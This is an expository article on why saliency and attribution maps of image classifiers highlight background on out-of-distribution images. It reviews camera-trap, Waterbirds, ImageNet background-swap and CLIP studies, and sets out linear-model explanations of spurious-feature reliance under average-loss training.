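# Why saliency maps highlight the background on out-of-distribution images

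## Saliency maps, average-error training and shifted images

A saliency map, or attribution map, is an image-sized array that scores how much each pixel or region of a photograph contributed to an image classifier's output. People usually view it as a heat map laid over the photograph. Engineers and doctors use these maps to check classifiers. If a classifier labels a photograph "coyote", the map should show whether the coyote's pixels produced the label. On images unlike the training data, the map often marks branches, ground or sky as well as the animal, or instead of it. In *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) found such maps even where the predicted label was correct.

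Camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion, offer an unusually clean case. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) assembled 57,868 camera-trap photographs from 20 sites in the American Southwest, with 15 animal classes. They trained classifiers on ten of the sites and kept the others for validation and testing. Because the sites are all in one region, the species stay much the same from site to site while the scenery changes. Thousands of photographs from one site can share the same bush and horizon, and each site has its own mix of species, so the background carries some information about the label. A classifier that had learned to use this information would do worse at a new site, and the error rate did rise from 19% to 41% at new sites.

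In a photograph of an animal, the object is the pixels inside a mask drawn around the animal, and the background is everything outside the mask.

### Empirical risk minimisation

An image classifier turns a photograph into one number per class, the class score, and the class with the highest score becomes the predicted label. Training adjusts the classifier's internal weights. The usual recipe is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means making the average loss on the training examples as small as possible. Given $n$ training photographs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, ERM looks for the classifier $f$ that minimises

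$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big).$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how bad one prediction is. For classifiers it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. The loss on a coyote photograph is then about 0.05 if the model gives "coyote" a probability of 95%, and about 3 if it gives 5%.

The ERM formula has no term for which pixels the classifier uses or where a photograph was taken. Two classifiers that output the same probabilities on every training photograph have the same average loss, even if one responds to the shape of the ears and the other to a bush at the site where most of the coyotes pass. ERM favors any feature that lowers the average loss, and the bush can lower it as much as the ears. The formula also places no condition on images outside the training set, so the two classifiers' predictions could differ completely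 at the next site.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gave the standard illustration. In an imagined training set, most cows stand on green pasture and most camels in desert. A network can reach a low training error by separating green landscapes from beige ones, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. Pooling the two collections in equal parts gives 85% and removes the variation between countries, which was the only clue that grass is an unstable guide.

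ERM still has strong theoretical backing when the test images come from the same distribution as the training images, as *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) notes. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) also cites benchmark work in which ERM was state of the art on many problems with distribution shift.

### Environments and kinds of shift

An environment is one source of data with its own conditions, such as a camera location, a hospital or a photo collection. Formally, each environment $e$ has its own joint distribution $P_e(X,Y)$ of images and labels, and a classifier has a separate expected loss in each:

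$$R^e(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

The training environments are a small subset of those in which someone might use the classifier. ERM on pooled data minimises the average of the training environments' losses, weighted by each environment's share of the photographs, so an environment with no photographs gets no weight. Arjovsky and colleagues set the stricter target of minimising the largest $R^e$ over all environments, including those from which nobody has collected data.

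An out-of-distribution (OOD) image comes from a different distribution than the training images. The term describes the image's source, so a photograph of a coyote from a new camera counts as OOD even if it looks ordinary to a person. Li and colleagues used a four-location version of the camera-trap data, training on three locations and testing on the fourth. In medicine, images from a new hospital are OOD for the same reason. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained on radiographs from one American hospital and tested on radiographs from another in California and two in Hanoi.

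Comparing environments also helps separate core features from spurious correlations. A core feature predicts the label in every environment considered, while a spurious correlation between a feature and the label holds in the training data but fails elsewhere. A background feature can be core. For example, if every coyote at every site considered stood beside the same shrub, the shrub would be a good predictor of the label.

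Moving the classifier to a new site can change three things, often together.

The background can change because the new camera faces different rocks and shrubs, while the animal's pixels could in principle stay the same.

The object's appearance can change. Beery and colleagues list six common difficulties in camera-trap photographs: poor light, motion blur, small or distant animals, occlusion by bushes or rocks, camouflage, and animals too close to fit in the frame. Most of these affect the animal more than the background. *WildIng* (2026) attributes motion blur, for example, to low shutter speed. Because the camera is fixed, a slow shutter blurs a moving coyote but not a still bush.

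Finally, corruption such as sensor noise, heavy compression or a fogged lens can alter both the object and the background. A change of camera type has a similar effect. For example, of three sites that Beery and colleagues show, two use infrared cameras and one uses a white flash.

The evidence suggests that new backgrounds do not account for all of the added error at new sites. Beery and colleagues also trained a classifier on photographs cropped to a box around the animal, and its error still rose from 8% at familiar sites to 20% at new ones. The crop removed most of the background, leaving some ground around the legs, but the proportional increase in error was slightly larger than on full images. A new region may also contain species absent from the training data, a problem no saliency map can fix. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) names both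 new species and new backgrounds as causes of steep losses in accuracy.

### The attribution methods

Write $S_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$ on image $x$. The simplest map is the input gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed as

$$M_{ij}=\max_{r}\left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_{ijr}}\right|,$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $r$ runs over the colour channels. A pixel is bright if a tiny change in its value would change the score a lot. The reasoning starts from a linear model, in which each pixel has a fixed weight and the size of that weight is a fair measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient supplies the weights. Taking the absolute value discards the sign. A patch of grass that counts against "coyote"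 can therefore shine as brightly as one that counts in favour. Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels to fall on the object, and nothing in the formula guarantees that.

The gradient has a blind spot where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a function of a single input that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only thing that raised the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, to the real image:

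$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Each pixel gets credit for the change in score that builds up as the picture fades in from black. In the one-input example, the integral is one half and the factor in front is 2, so the input gets the full credit of 1. In general, the attributions add up to $S_c(x)-S_c(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The map depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black gets no credit, even if the classifier uses it, and night photographs have many such pixels.

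Grad-CAM works on a coarser level. A convolutional network, the usual kind of image classifier in this literature, passes the image through layers of filters, and each filter produces a small grid of activations, or channel, that records where its pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the channels $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and give each a single weight, the average of the score's gradient over the $Z$ cells of the grid:

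$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

The Grad-CAM map is bright where channels that raise the class score are active. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so only evidence for the class remains. Interpolation then enlarges the map from a coarse grid to the size of the photograph. In VGG-16, a common network, the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a standard 224-pixel image. A distant coyote may occupy only a cell or two. For networks that average their last channels and apply one linear layer, Grad-CAM without the ReLU is equivalent to an older method, the class activation map, which is a rearrangement of the class score.

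The averaging step gives each channel a single weight. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that this assumes the channel matters equally everywhere in the picture. The assumption is reasonable when the object fills the frame but doubtful otherwise. If a channel responds to both a coyote's leg and a thin branch, Grad-CAM applies the same weight in both places, even if only the leg affected the score.

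In their general forms, LIME and SHAP don't use gradients. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels, greys out random sets of patches, and records the classifier's output for each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear model to these results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The patches with the largest positive coefficients form the map. Ribeiro and colleagues intend the linear model to describe the classifier only near that one photograph, since a patch that matters there may not matter in general.

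*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which starts from the model's average prediction and reveals the features of the image one at a time. A feature's credit is the change in the prediction when it is revealed, averaged over every possible order. The order matters because features interact. For example, a bush may add a lot to the coyote score if it is revealed first and almost nothing once the coyote is visible. An image has too many possible orders to compute them all, so practical versions sample or approximate. One of them, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with a particular choice of weights.

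### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Suppose the classifier at the new site correctly labels a coyote, but the saliency map is bright on a branch. The branch may have raised the coyote score, in which case the map is right and the fault is in the model. Or the score may have come from the coyote, in which case the fault is in the map. Which explanation is correct depends on reliance, which is how much the model's output changes when someone changes a feature, regardless of what the map shows. Retraining might fix a fault in the model, but it would be wasted effort if the fault is in the map.

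Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to rely on the background. They chose 20 training photographs of wolves and huskies in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. For a husky that the classifier had mistaken for a wolf, the LIME map correctly marked the snow.

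Grad-CAM's averaging can also produce a highlight, and so can the photograph itself, since some regions stand out under almost any processing. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), a study of mammograms, includes controls for both the image and the classifier, including a filter that marks small conspicuous spots without using a classifier and a network with random weights instead of learned ones. A pattern in the maps that also appears under these controls is weak evidence about what the trained classifier uses.

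*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. The distinction comes from research on language models but applies directly to images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) states faithfulness for images as a testable requirement that the map identify all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

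A saliency map's faithfulness to the model and its plausibility to people do not imply each other. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) describes a model that should recognise a baseball bat but relies on the hitter and the glove instead. A faithful map of that model does not highlight the bat, and most people would call it a bad map. The paper also distinguishes models that ignore the spurious features, models that depend on them entirely, and models that use them only under some conditions. A camera-trap classifier could easily be the conditional kind, using the animal's shape when the animal is near and the vegetation when it is far away. The map for one photograph would then be little help in working out which features the model used in the next.

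Human judgement cannot settle whether a saliency map is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who already understood the model would not need the explanation, so people rating a map are judging its plausibility. Scoring a map against a hand-drawn outline of the animal has the same problem, because the outline records what the model ought to use. Li and colleagues judged example maps by plausibility and used a separate numerical score for fidelity to the model.

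Saliency maps also vary in how faithfully they reflect the model. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with a direct test, in which they covered patches of the image and measured the change in the model's score. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, compared with 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older gradient method. With a correlation of only 0.254, a Grad-CAM map can still differ greatly from what affects the model's score.

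A saliency map that misrepresents the model's reasoning is most dangerous when it looks convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not match the model's reasoning. Hospitals face a similar risk. Radiologists may see a heat map beside each prediction, and Chapagai and colleagues found that anatomically plausible maps did not reliably identify the correct decisions. In the camera-trap case, a classifier could rely on the bush while its map highlighted the coyote. Anyone inspecting the maps would judge the classifier sound, and would discover the fault only when it was used at a site without the bush.

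## What has been observed on shifted photographs

*Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) contains an early example of a saliency map highlighting the background. The classifier, a small convolutional network called ResNet-18, was trained on photographs in which most of the dogs were in water. For a photograph of a dog in water, the gradient map highlighted both the dog and the water. Zhang and colleagues also included maps that highlighted other settings, but did not report how often this happened. The example suggests that the network had learned to use water, but it does not show what happens to the map when the water is gone, because the photograph had the familiar background.

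Similar pictures have appeared since, often in papers that propose a new training method. In *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the heat maps of a standard pretrained model are bright on the flowers around a butterfly and the branches around a bird, and on similar scenery in images from other datasets. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) includes Grad-CAM maps of standard models that spread over the background. Such papers compare the standard model's map with the new method's, so the researchers have a reason to pick a striking example. The pictures are therefore poor evidence of how common such maps are, though they are good evidence that the maps exist.

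### Maps at an unfamiliar camera site

Li and colleagues directly tested how a shift in the photographs affects saliency maps. They started with ResNet-50, a network already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled images. They trained it further on data from three environments and tested it on a fourth, repeating this until they had tested it on each environment.

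The experiments used two image datasets, Terra Incognita and VLCS. Terra Incognita is the four-site version of the camera-trap data, with ten classes and sites called Locations 38, 43, 46 and 100. VLCS combines four older photo collections (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09 and VOC2007) that share five classes, including birds, cars and chairs, and each collection counts as an environment. The VLCS collections differ in photographic style as well as background, so they isolate the effect of new scenery less well than the camera-trap data.

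Li and colleagues compared ERM with two training methods designed for distribution shift. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss of the worst-performing group of training examples instead of the average loss. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, aims to find features for which the same final classifier works best in every training environment. Both methods should discourage a model from using a bush that predicts coyotes at only one site.

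The pictures suggest that neither did so reliably. When Location 46 was the new site, the Grad-CAM maps of all three models marked background along with the animal, even at the familiar sites. At Location 46 the maps marked tree branches, although the predicted labels were correct. In the VLCS examples, a bird and a chair, ERM's maps also marked background, and Li and colleagues judged this to be worse on photographs from the new collection.

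Two other attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based approximation of SHAP), also put much of their attribution on branches and ground when applied to the ERM model at Location 46. Grad-CAM's averaging can highlight a branch that did not affect the score. Integrated Gradients has no such step, so its result helps rule out that explanation. However, all three methods use gradients of the same network, and a branch with sharp edges could stand out in any of them.

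The evidence for background focus is weak mainly because it consists of a few pictures. Li and colleagues did not report a background share, which is the fraction of a map's total positive attribution that falls on background pixels. Branches could therefore dominate the map in most correctly labelled photographs, or in one out of fifty. The camera-trap examples also come from the site where ERM's accuracy was lowest, at 35.7%. Li and colleagues could have approximated the background share, because Beery and colleagues had already collected boxes around the animals, using at least three annotators per image.

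Accuracy experiments make it plausible that background matters at these sites. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) compares classifiers trained on whole camera-trap photographs, on crops around the animal, and on crops with the remaining background erased. Both kinds of crop narrowed the performance gap between familiar and new locations. Performance on the plain crops was still around 15% lower at new locations, in line with the earlier crop experiment by Beery and colleagues. These experiments did not involve saliency maps, so they do not show whether the branches in any particular map contributed to the score.

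### Insertion scores at familiar and new sites

Most of the numbers Li and colleagues report are insertion scores. To compute one, they blurred the photograph, restored its pixels in the order the map ranked them, and tracked the score of the correct class. The insertion score is the area under the resulting curve, scaled so that the intact photograph scores 1. A high value means the top-ranked pixels brought the class score back quickly.

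| Training method | Camera traps, familiar sites | Camera traps, new site | Relative drop | VLCS, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.778 | 0.584 | 24.9% | 0.819 |
| GroupDRO | 0.742 | 0.597 | 19.5% | 0.766 |
| IRM | 0.612 | 0.520 | 15.0% | 0.760 |

Each figure is an average over the four choices of test environment. (The paper's text puts GroupDRO's drop at 20.8%, but the scores work out to 19.5%.)

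Insertion scores fall substantially at new sites for all three methods, which is the study's best quantitative evidence that the maps change under shift. But these scores don't measure how much a map focuses on the background. If a model identified coyotes entirely by a bush and its map marked the bush, restoring the bush would bring the coyote score back at once, so the insertion score would be high even though the whole map was on the background. A map could also mark a distant, blurry coyote accurately and score badly because the network responds only once most of the picture is restored. The averages also combine correctly labelled photographs with the rest, so they cannot support the claim that maps go wrong when predictions are right.

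Li and colleagues also conclude that GroupDRO and IRM are even worse than ERM at keeping explanations robust. This does not follow from the size of the drops, because ERM's score fell the most, in both absolute and relative terms. IRM's score fell the least, partly because it was already low at familiar sites.

At new sites, IRM scored lower on average than ERM on both datasets. On VLCS, ERM had the highest score of the three methods in every collection, although its margin over GroupDRO on LabelMe was only 0.001. On the camera traps, GroupDRO scored slightly higher on average than ERM, 0.597 to 0.584, but only because of Location 100, where GroupDRO scored 0.678 and ERM scored 0.517. ERM scored higher at each of the other three sites, averaging 0.606 to GroupDRO's 0.570. These results give some support for preferring ERM on this measure, but one camera site is enough to reverse the camera-trap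 average.

A second measure in the same study gave the opposite result. Li and colleagues blended a photograph from the new environment with one from a familiar environment, then compared the blend's saliency map with a blend of the two photographs' own maps. Lower mismatch is better, and they scaled it so that ERM's average was 1. GroupDRO scored 0.992 on the camera traps and 0.956 on VLCS, and IRM scored 0.967 and 0.918, so both did slightly better than ERM. Li and colleagues built their own training method around this measure, which, like the first, does not measure where the attribution falls.

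Insertion scores also have no obvious connection to accuracy. At Location 100, GroupDRO had the best insertion score of the three methods but the worst accuracy, at 41.2% compared with 49.8% for ERM and 54.6% for IRM. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of photographs, averaged only 0.486 on insertion at new camera sites, but its average accuracy was 47.9%, slightly above ERM's 46.1%. These comparisons are weak evidence because Li and colleagues took the accuracy figures from an earlier benchmark study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, so the scores and accuracies may not describe the same trained networks.

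### Small objects and replaced backgrounds

Swapping the background while keeping the object's pixels fixed gives better evidence about the background, because it shows whether the prediction changes. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) swapped backgrounds on a large scale and also varied the object's size and position. Objects in ImageNet are usually near the centre and fill about half of the image on average, so putting a small object in a corner also departs from the training data.

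Fatima and colleagues cut out each object using its bounding box and filled the hole with software that generates plausible scenery. They then pasted the object, at one of three sizes, into the centre or top right corner of either its own filled-in background or the background of a randomly chosen image. The accuracies below are for ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, with the object in the centre. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, it gets 85.9%.

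| Part of the image that the object's box covers | Own background | Random background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 79.8% | 67.4% | 12.4 points |
| 9/64 | 74.4% | 50.8% | 23.6 points |
| 1/16 | 59.6% | 20.2% | 39.5 points |

The pasted object is the same in both columns of a row, so the difference between the columns measures the background's effect. This difference roughly triples as the object shrinks. Shrinking the object also lowers accuracy on its own background, probably because detail disappears. Position had a smaller effect than size. For the smallest objects on random backgrounds, moving the object to the corner lowered accuracy from 20.2% to 15.0%.

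The pasted boxes include a little of the original surroundings, which should make the effect of the swap look smaller than it is. The random scenery can also contain evidence for its own class, so the network may have been following a misleading cue as well as missing a helpful one. This report counts both as reliance on the background. Accuracy was much lower when Fatima and colleagues chose backgrounds from classes that the network could often recognise with the object removed, such as volleyball and snorkel. For the smallest objects, it fell from 57.4% to 8.2% in the centre and to 1.0% in the corner. This version had only ten object classes, most of them dog breeds.

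*Corner Cases* uses saliency maps only as illustrations. In one pair, ConvNeXt-Base correctly classified a tench, a kind of fish, in the centre of the picture but labelled it "zucchini" when it was off-centre. In another, the predicted label changed from "goldfish" to "sea lion" when the fish's box shrank from 112 to 84 pixels across. Fatima and colleagues interpret the Grad-CAM maps as showing that the highlighting moved from the object to the background. Both examples involve wrong predictions, so they are not evidence about the coyotes of Li and colleagues, which were labelled correctly.

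Further training can produce saliency maps that mostly highlight the object instead of the background. A pretrained ResNet-50 mistook a small stick insect for a whiptail lizard, apparently because of the outdoor setting. After Fatima and colleagues trained the network further on equal numbers of images from every combination of object size, position and background, it recognised the insect, and the map mostly highlighted the insect's body. For the smallest centred objects on random backgrounds, accuracy rose from about 12% to 55%. The extra training used ordinary ERM, so minimising average loss does not by itself make a model rely on the background. A lot depends on whether the background helps predict the label in the training images.

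### Maps for easy and hard subgroups

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of one set of photographs and pasted onto landscapes from another. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji et al., 2026) cites figures showing that models trained with ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM) average 97.3% accuracy but get only 63.3% on the worst combination of bird and background. This is strong evidence that these models use the background.

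Garg and colleagues built a network that separates waterbirds on water from waterbirds on land without using background labels. After a first round of training, they sorted the examples of each class into "easy" ones that the network had classified correctly and "hard" ones that it had not, and gave each group its own output. The network assigned 89.5% of the waterbirds on water to the easy waterbird output and 74.4% of the waterbirds on land to the hard one.

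Grad-CAM maps for the easy waterbird output highlight the lake surface and the wake behind the bird. Maps for the hard output highlight the bird's body, whether the bird is in front of water or forest. Garg and colleagues chose five samples per output at random, which makes these pictures more trustworthy than hand-picked ones, but five is very few and there is no mask-based statistic. The percentages above measure how the network sorted the birds, not where the maps fell.

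The design also partly explains the contrast. Training pushed the easy waterbird output to be high for easy waterbirds and low for everything else, including hard waterbirds. Most easy waterbirds are on water and most hard ones are on land, so water is a useful feature for that output. The maps are therefore reasonable evidence that Grad-CAM can detect a difference in the features two outputs use. They are weaker evidence about the map of an ordinary classifier, which has one output per class and isn't trained to distinguish easy waterbirds from hard ones.

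### Error maps in diffusion classifiers

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. One can also use it to classify a photograph by adding noise to the photograph, having the model predict that noise under a prompt for each class, and picking the class whose prompt gives the smallest error. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) examines such a classifier built on Stable Diffusion 2, a public image generator.

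Fathi and colleagues' heat maps show reconstruction error, which is how far each pixel differs from the original photograph after the model performs one denoising step. The researchers divided the error on the object by the error on the background. This ratio was between 0.40 and 0.50 with ordinary backgrounds and fell to between 0.25 and 0.35 with backgrounds altered to clash in colour or texture. The drop is in the direction expected under a shift, and unlike most of the observations above, it is measured from the maps themselves.

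The ratio of object error to background error is less informative than it looks. Fathi and colleagues do not state whether they corrected for area. If they compared total errors, an object that fills a third of the image would give a ratio of 0.5 even if the error were uniform. If the objects kept their size, area alone could not explain the further fall in the ratio, but a busier background could, because busy textures are harder to reconstruct. More fundamentally, the classifier chooses between prompts by comparing their errors, so error on a patch of gravel that is the same under "dog" and "cat" does not affect the label. A map of where the two prompts' errors differ would be closer to an attribution map.

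The accuracy results are more convincing than the error maps, and they suggest that diffusion classifiers rely heavily on the background. On 20 ImageNet classes, the diffusion classifier's accuracy fell from 91.4% with the original backgrounds to 76.8% with altered colours and 72.4% with altered textures. OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text and shares the diffusion classifier's text encoder, lost 5.5 and 7.4 points on the same tests. With the background removed, the diffusion classifier scored 81.3% and OpenCLIP 97.1%, almost its original accuracy. Replacing the background with scenery generated from the class name raised the diffusion classifier's accuracy to 97.0%.

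### Errors with the map on the object

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, come closest to counting how often maps fall on the background. They studied CLIP, a family of models trained to match photographs with captions. Their method groups similar image patches, hides one group at a time from the model, and measures how much the image's match with the label's text weakens. They compared the resulting maps with automatically drawn object masks and sorted CLIP's errors into object-driven and background-driven ones.

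CounterAnimals is a benchmark with an "easy" set of animal photographs and a "hard" set meant to have unusual backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, but only 6.23% of the errors in the easy set and 7.26% in the hard set were background-driven. On these figures, background-driven errors account for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. In about 60% of the errors, the saliency map highlighted the animal but CLIP confused it with a similar-looking one, such as calling a jaguar a cheetah.

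The share of errors driven by the background depends a lot on the images. Agarwal and colleagues also used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 kinds of scenery, from beaches to kitchens, and the share rose to 15.6%. When they also shrank the objects, it was between 28% and 51% across 18 versions of CLIP and similar models, which fits well with Fatima and colleagues' results on small objects. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy almost as much as shrinking the objects did, but increased background-driven errors much less.

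These counts are rough because each error goes into only one of two categories. A map that is mostly on the jaguar can count as object-driven even if a fair amount of it is on the grass. Agarwal and colleagues also counted only errors, which leaves out correct predictions with maps on the background, like those Li and colleagues described at Location 46. In one example from Agarwal and colleagues, CLIP correctly identifies a water ouzel, a small river bird, but the map is on the surrounding water.

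## Why average-error training puts background into the class score

Training can put background into the class score in two ways. If the scenery helps predict the label, ERM favours a classifier that uses it. Training can also mix scenery unrelated to the label into the parts of the network that detect the animal, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

### An example with two readings

Suppose a classifier must tell coyotes from bobcats using only two numbers from each photograph. The object reading $a$ comes from the animal's pixels and averages $+1$ for coyotes and $-1$ for bobcats. The background reading $b$ comes from the scenery and averages $+0.5$ for coyotes and $-0.5$ for bobcats, because coyotes appear near bushes more often than bobcats do. Each reading has independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, and the two species are equally common.

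Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of "coyote", which is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "bobcat":

$$\log\frac{P(\text{coyote}\mid a,b)}{P(\text{bobcat}\mid a,b)}=\frac{(a+1)^2-(a-1)^2}{2}+\frac{(b+0.5)^2-(b-0.5)^2}{2}=2a+b.$$

The average logarithmic loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true ones. With enough training photographs, ERM therefore gives the object a weight of 2 and the background a weight of 1.

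ERM keeps the background term because it lowers the average loss. The best classifier that ignores the scenery, $2a$, gives the wrong species a probability of about 22% on average. Adding the background reading with a small weight $w$ changes the average loss at a rate of about $-0.5\times 0.22=-0.11$ per unit of $w$, where 0.5 is how far the scenery points towards the correct species on average. The loss keeps falling until $w=1$, where it has dropped from 0.36 to 0.30 and the error rate has dropped from 15.9% to 13.2%.

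More photographs from the same sites would not remove the background term, because the best possible classifier for those sites includes it. At a new site where bushes are associated just as strongly with bobcats, this classifier would be wrong 25.1% of the time, while the classifier that ignores the background would still be wrong 15.9% of the time.

The balance between the two weights depends on how clearly the images show the animal. A reading with averages $\pm\mu$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$ gets a weight of $2\mu/\sigma^2$. If blur raised the variance of the object reading to 4 throughout the training set, the object's weight would fall to 0.5, half that of the background. If the variance were 0.01, the object's weight would be 200 and the background would hardly affect the score.

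A deep network can behave as if it adds a score for the object to a score for the background. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) fed a network trained on Waterbirds the bird alone, the landscape alone and the combined picture. The class scores for the combined picture were close to the sum of the scores for the other two.

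### Background use when the object would be enough

In the example, the background is useful because the object reading is noisy. A clear view of an animal is usually enough to identify it, yet classifiers trained with ERM still use the background. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, looked for the reason in deliberately easy tasks, where the core features determine the label perfectly and a linear boundary separates the classes. The spurious feature takes only two values in training and is independent of the core features within each class. They proved that linear classifiers can still learn to use the spurious feature, through what they call statistical skew and geometric skew.

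Statistical skew matters because training stops after a finite time. In their simplest case, the object reading always equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and the background reading equals the label in a share $p$ of the photographs and its opposite in the rest. With weight $u$ on the object and $v$ on the background, the average exponential loss, which behaves much like the logarithmic loss here, is

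$$L(u,v)=p\,e^{-(u+v)}+(1-p)\,e^{-(u-v)}.$$

If both weights start at zero, gradient descent first increases the object's weight $u$ at a rate of 1 and the background's weight $v$ at a rate of $2p-1$. For $p=0.95$ the second rate is 0.9, so the background initially gains weight almost as fast as the object. The background's weight stops growing when the two terms of the loss balance, at $v=\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or about 1.47. The object's weight keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of training time. It is about 6.1 after 1,000 units of time and 13.0 after a million, so training a thousand times longer only cuts the ratio of background weight to object weight from 0.24 to 0.11.

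Reversing the background wouldn't cause errors with a leftover weight of this size, since 6.1 is much larger than 1.47. To cause errors, the reversed background would also have to be about four times as strong as in training. But the leftover weight contributes to the score of every photograph, including those the classifier labels correctly.

Nagarajan and colleagues also tested statistical skew in neural networks. They made two copies of every image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that contradicted it. Then they duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Duplication adds no new points, so the geometry of the data stays the same. Networks trained on the skewed data relied more on the spurious feature. This happened in a handwritten-digit task and in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes,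 where the feature was a coloured line.

Geometric skew would remain even if training never stopped. When a linear boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent slowly approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. In the simple case above, that classifier ignores the background. But in real image data, Nagarajan and colleagues found that fitting more examples takes larger weights. They suspect this is because larger collections contain more difficult examples.

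This makes the background a cheap shortcut. A classifier that uses only the object needs weights large enough for every photograph. One that also uses the background can get most of the score from it wherever the background matches the label. It then needs object weights mainly for the few remaining photographs, with some extra to outweigh the misleading background there. Let $r$ be the size of the object weights needed for those few photographs alone, divided by the size needed for all of them. With background values of $\pm1$, the background's weight in the max-margin classifier satisfies

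$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w_{\text{background}}\;\le\;\frac1r-1.$$

If $r$ is 0.04, the background's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then moves the score by at least 1.2, which is enough to mislabel a photograph that scored exactly 1. If $r$ is 0.9, the background's weight is at most about 0.11. A camera site where nearly all the coyotes stand by one bush would have few exceptions, so its $r$ would be small.

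These proofs cover only linear classifiers. For deep networks, the argument about weight sizes is an analogy, though a reasonable one. Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to CIFAR-10 photographs and made its colour predict the class during training. When the colour no longer predicted the class, a ResNet's accuracy fell by about 10% or more.

### Simple features and fading gradients

Another explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on the simplest feature that works. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces its best decision boundary needs. A feature that separates two classes at a single threshold needs one piece, while one whose values alternate between the classes in five bands needs four.

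Shah and colleagues trained networks on images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a vehicle in the bottom half. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. They then shuffled one half at a time among the test images. Shuffling the digits lowered accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles had essentially no effect, so the networks relied entirely on the digits. In a synthetic version, networks relied on a simple feature that could predict the label only 95% of the time, though more complicated features could predict it every time. Neither combining several networks nor adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed examples, helped.

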